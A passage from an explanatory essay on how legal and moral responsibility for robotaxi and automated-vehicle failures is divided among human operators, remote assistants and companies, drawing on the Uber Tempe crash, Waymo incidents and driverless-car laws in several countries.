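Responsibility for the crash lies partly with the operator, who knew she had to watch the road but streamed a television show instead. It also lies with the people at Uber who removed the second crew member, held back automatic braking and seldom checked the recordings, even though they knew some operators were breaking the phone ban.

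Of these people, only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was criminally charged. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she probably could have prevented the death, or at least slowed the car a good deal, by doing her job. The concept fits the outcome better than it fits her conduct, partly because it is much easier for a prosecutor to prove that one person was watching a television show than that a series of engineering and staffing decisions by different people amounted to a crime.

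An operator who had watched the road throughout but trusted the car for one second too long would be a better example of a crumple zone than Vasquez. She would have had the same 0.2 seconds' warning, but distraction by a television show could not explain the crash.

### The remote assistant

When the Waymo car in Austin passed the school bus, it was following the assistant's answer and no longer responding to the boarding children, who were the reason for stopping.

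The assistant may not meet the tracing condition. To meet it, assistants have to understand what the car will do with their answer, and a prompt that combines two questions doesn't make this clear. Waymo also describes the work as advice. A company can't reasonably tell its assistants that they only advise and then treat them as the decision-makers after an accident. The people who wrote the prompt, chose the images and set the target for handling time understood the system better and had more time to think.

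The volume of requests is another reason for caution. In the earlier staffing example, 70 assistants shared 25 requests a minute, so each would answer about 170 in an eight-hour shift. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, an assistant makes a mistake roughly every six shifts. Nearly all of these mistakes will be harmless, and it is a matter of luck whose mistake involves a child. Punishing that assistant wouldn't change the error rate much, but it might lead the others to answer "wait" whenever they are unsure, which would leave more cars stopped in the road.

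By contrast, an assistant who falls asleep or approves every request without looking knows what the job requires and has chosen not to do it, much as Vasquez had.

### The fleet operator

During the San Francisco blackout, a Waymo car sat in front of a fire crew, though nobody at the company had decided to leave it there. Waymo had a good reason for making its cars wait for confirmation at some dark traffic signals, but the system had no way to respond when a stopped car became the bigger danger.

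Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands. One team wrote the confirmation rule, another planned the staffing, and a third ran the hotline. Each team may have done its work competently without anyone understanding how the three parts would interact in a blackout. In that case no individual meets the tracing condition, although the company as a whole could have found the problem by running a simulation.

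Individuals at a fleet centre can also become crumple zones. According to the rival account of the Wuhan stoppage, engineers gave the cars an unauthorised order to stop. If so, the order is easy to trace to them, but somebody else built the system that allowed such an order to stop 100 cars at once. Blaming only the engineers would leave that system in place.

### How four laws assign the role

| Law | Human role | What the law asks of that person | Who else is responsible |
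|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2021 | Technical supervisor | Assess and approve manoeuvres; switch the system off when the car signals a need | The car's keeper, who is liable to victims without fault |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | User-in-charge, on trips that have one | Take over after the car demands it | The company behind the driving system; a licensed operator on trips without a user-in-charge |
| Slovakia, December 2026 | Supervising operator | Watch one or more cars, but drive only one at a time | The licensed operating company |
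| California, July 2028 | Remote driver and local incident technician | Drive with a valid licence; attend the scene | The manufacturer that holds the permit |

Germany's technical supervisor must be a natural person with a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. The law ties the supervisor's duties to signals from the car and doesn't require constant watching. The keeper, usually the company that runs the cars, must buy liability insurance that also covers the supervisor. An injured person can therefore claim from the keeper without proving that the supervisor made a mistake.

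Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in protecting the person in the car. While an authorised system is driving, the user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. The user must respond to a request to take over, called a transition demand, and becomes responsible again when the time allowed for the transition runs out. The company that obtained the authorisation must ensure that the car keeps driving safely and legally. Most of the Act still awaits detailed regulations, and the government has been aiming to implement it in the second half of 2027.

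On trips without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems. Remote driving needed separate rules because a car under remote control isn't driving itself. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a separate licence for companies whose staff drive remotely, with a safety case and a duty of candour towards the regulator. It wanted to prohibit remote driving from abroad because British courts could hardly enforce the rules there. It also argued that remote drivers shouldn't be prosecuted for faults beyond their control, such as a lost connection.

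Slovakia's rules took effect on 1 December 2026. Refresher, a Slovak news site, reports that the supervising operator works from a control centre in Slovakia and must be over 18, have at least three years' driving experience and be trained by the manufacturer. These requirements are much less strict than Germany's. The operating company needs a licence from the transport ministry and may use only approved stretches of road. No car had received permission when the rules took effect.

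Every Slovak car must also have a recorder that saves the 30 seconds before a safety event and the 10 seconds after it, and keeps them for two years. The recording is long enough to show whether a person received a warning and how they responded, but it wouldn't show that a company had cut its staff a month earlier. Investigators who rely on it alone are therefore more likely to begin their explanation with the person nearest the crash.

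Slovakia also allows the driver of an ordinary car with a self-driving function to do other things while it is on. The driver has to take over when the car asks, and in a critical situation even when it doesn't. Germany similarly requires the driver of a Level 3 car to take over when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used. Such rules risk creating a moral crumple zone by law, because a driver who may legally read a book can't also be expected to notice a hazard that the car has missed. Britain avoids this contradiction because the user's duty to take over begins when the car demands it.

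France divides the remote role between an authorised operator, who carries out remote interventions, and a supervisor, who checks that operators follow the procedures. A decree of August 2022 set out this division, according to a paper by the transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility (DGITM, 2024). Investigators can therefore question the supervisor about the procedures as well as the operator about a particular intervention.

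### California's SB 1246

California already requires companies to answer emergency calls quickly and to act on emergency zone orders. But Conklin (2026), writing for the association of California cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, pointed out that companies had no duty to send anyone to a stuck car. Firefighters and police could be left to deal with it.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of it will apply from 1 July 2028. The official digest of the final law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), sets out these duties for the companies:

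- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California for that class of vehicle.
- The company must immediately dispatch a local incident technician after a crash or other incident, or when an emergency official asks for one.
- In a fleetwide emergency or system failure that could obstruct traffic or emergency services, the company must immediately tell the affected local authorities where its cars are and what state they are in. It must send technicians to cars that it can't recover remotely.
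- The company must record how it handled such incidents and report to the DMV every quarter.

By law, remote staff for commercial cars without manual controls must be able to put the car in neutral, move it as an official directs, or switch it off and keep it where it is. An official's order here overrides the company's preference.

Most of the political argument concerned remote assistants. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have required them, like remote drivers, to be in the United States and hold a Californian licence, and would have set a minimum staffing ratio. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill treated assistants and remote drivers alike despite their very different tasks, and that a ratio of one person to three cars ignored how often cars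 request help. Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author, wanted to end what his office's *No Driver, No Oversight?* called "the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles with no accountability".

The legislators' ratio of one person for every three cars would have required Waymo to have 1,000 people on duty for its fleet of 3,000, instead of about 70. The objection to this ratio has some merit, because the right number of people depends on how often cars request help and on surges in those requests. But Waymo and its competitors won't publish their request rates, so legislators had little basis for a better formula.

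According to the final digest, the location and licence rules apply only to remote drivers. Tesla's remote drivers already work in the United States, and Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, who prompted much of the concern, seem to be unaffected. The rules will matter more if other companies adopt remote driving.

The bill's staffing requirements also changed. The June version, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), required enough remote staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents. According to the digest of the final law, the company must ensure a response through staffing only for local technicians. For remote support, it must maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous sessions. A company could have plenty of capacity and still have a long queue, as Waymo did in December 2025,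 because it had too few people to answer.

The final law is also less strict than Cortese's first proposal about how quickly technicians must reach the scene. He proposed ten minutes, but the law leaves the DMV to publish reasonable response times by July 2028.

The committee's analysts worried that the June definition of a fleetwide emergency was too broad. It covered any event that affected, or could affect, several cars with the same software or communications. A minor fault in three cars might have triggered a notice, and dispatchers who get many notices may overlook a serious one. A threshold based on how many cars have stopped, and on which roads, would work better than one based on shared software, because nearly all of a company's cars run the same software.

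A city can sue if a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes during an emergency. The penalty is at most $10,000 per vehicle, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). If all 62 cars that Waymo had to fetch after the blackout had blocked an emergency operation for that long, the maximum penalty would have been $620,000, which a large robotaxi company can easily afford. The quarterly statistics that the DMV has to publish for each manufacturer may influence companies more.

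SB 1246 states that violations aren't crimes. It makes the company pay and leaves the individual assistant or technician out of it.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for automated driving systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system, present a safety case, monitor their cars in service and equip them to record relevant data. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

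The rules are set out in two texts with largely the same technical content because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other text, a global technical regulation, is also meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own procedures how much of the global text to adopt.

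Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The regulation contains very little on remote operation. It uses the word "remote" 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of a paper containing a request for better definitions. Remote termination disables the automated driving features until someone lifts the order, a power that belongs more to central control than to human assistance.

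The regulation also mentions "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". The drafting group couldn't agree on definitions, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to explain that the two terms mean the same thing. In both, the car needs support with a tactical decision while its system keeps performing the whole driving task. This matches the industry's view of remote assistance, but it doesn't resolve Koopman's objection that the remote person's answer may be the one that matters.

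In a work list summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the group put remote assistance first among the matters that the original versions don't address. National law therefore has to settle how remote assistants are trained, how many cars they serve and where they work. In October 2026 the United Kingdom proposed dividing remote support into termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. Its paper (collected by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) suggests agreeing on definitions first and perhaps adding requirements later. These could include a requirement for what a car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive, which would have been relevant in San Francisco.

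In another set of proposals from the same month, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the automation to keep the car under safe control until the person in the driver's seat has actually taken over. If the person doesn't engage in time, the car should cancel the handover and stop. Uber's system disengaged 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian in Tempe. Under the proposed rule, a manufacturer couldn't claim that such a handover had made the human responsible.

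The regulations don't decide who pays damages or goes to prison. But they rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, as a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. If a manufacturer has to explain in writing why its remote support is adequate, a court can later compare that explanation with what happened.

### The United States and China

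The United States has no binding federal standard for remote assistance. Its transport department published a national strategy on 3 September 2026 that announces rulemaking on the performance of automated driving systems. The strategy creates no new obligations, according to a Legal 500 article. A bill introduced in Congress in August would require an emergency hotline and minimum standards for supporting first responders, but it is unlikely to advance in this Congress, according to the same article.

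NHTSA's new voluntary guidance may include a chapter on remote assistance and operational oversight. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, so states will set the main rules for at least another year.

China regulates the human role more directly. In December 2023, its transport ministry issued guidelines that allowed fully driverless taxis to use remote safety staff, provided there was at least one person for every three cars. California considered the same ratio but dropped it. A ratio doesn't guarantee that staff pay attention. It also couldn't have prevented the Wuhan stoppage if the cause was a failed server or a faulty command, though more staff might have reached the passengers sooner.

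Shenzhen's 2022 city regulation is among the clearest Chinese rules on liability. If the car has a driver, the driver is liable for a violation or an accident that is the car's fault. If the car has no driver, its owner or manager is liable, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident. China's delegate told the UN forum that the country's national technical rule builds on the UN text but is more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

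### Why the company should pay

The company chooses the software, the prompts, the staffing and how fast to expand. It can correct thousands of cars, while an assistant can at most be more careful with the next answer. If the company has to pay for every injury its cars wrongly cause, it has a reason to compare the cost of a second assistant's opinion with the cost of a mistake.

Holding the company liable also makes it easier to compensate victims. A person hit by a robotaxi can't know whether the cause was a sensor, a software update, a remote operator's answer or a lost connection. Britain dealt with part of this problem in a 2018 law. The insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself, then claims the money back from whoever was at fault. The Law Commission wanted similar no-fault compensation for victims of remote driving.

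Koopman and the law professor William Widen suggest another approach, in which courts would ask whether the "computer driver" had driven as carefully as a competent human would have to. If it hadn't, the manufacturer would pay. The victim could then argue that the car ran a red light, for example, instead of having to find the defect in its neural network.

There are good objections to holding only the company responsible. A rich company may treat damages as a running cost and settle claims in secret, which keeps others from learning from them. A company with less money may go bankrupt after a serious accident, though compulsory insurance covers much of that risk. Employees who can't be held personally responsible may also be less willing to delay a launch when their manager is in a hurry.

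### Why some people should stay answerable

Artificial intelligence has no legal personality, but the law can hold companies liable as well as humans, and many countries allow courts to convict companies of crimes. The Slovak transport analyst Jozef Drahovský, quoted by Refresher, is therefore wrong to infer from AI's lack of legal personality that criminal liability always remains with a human.

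A better argument is that only people can understand a warning and decide to act on it. An engineer or manager who may have to explain a decision in court has a personal reason to ask for another test. The tracing condition also supports this argument, since it requires a particular person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

Responsibility can also fall on someone who is neither in the driver's seat nor at the remote assistant's desk. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act has companies nominate an individual who is responsible for the safety information they give the regulator. If a company gives false information or withholds information, the nominated person can also be guilty of an offence, unless they took reasonable precautions. This places the duty on someone who can read the whole safety case, rather than on an assistant who sees only a few camera images.

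A nominated manager can also be blamed for failures they couldn't prevent, if the company picks someone with a title and no power. Before blaming that person, a court should ask whether they could have delayed a software update, hired more assistants or taken cars off the road. In San Francisco, the manager would have needed the power to suspend the service when the first traffic signals went dark at noon, even though the cars could still handle the conditions.
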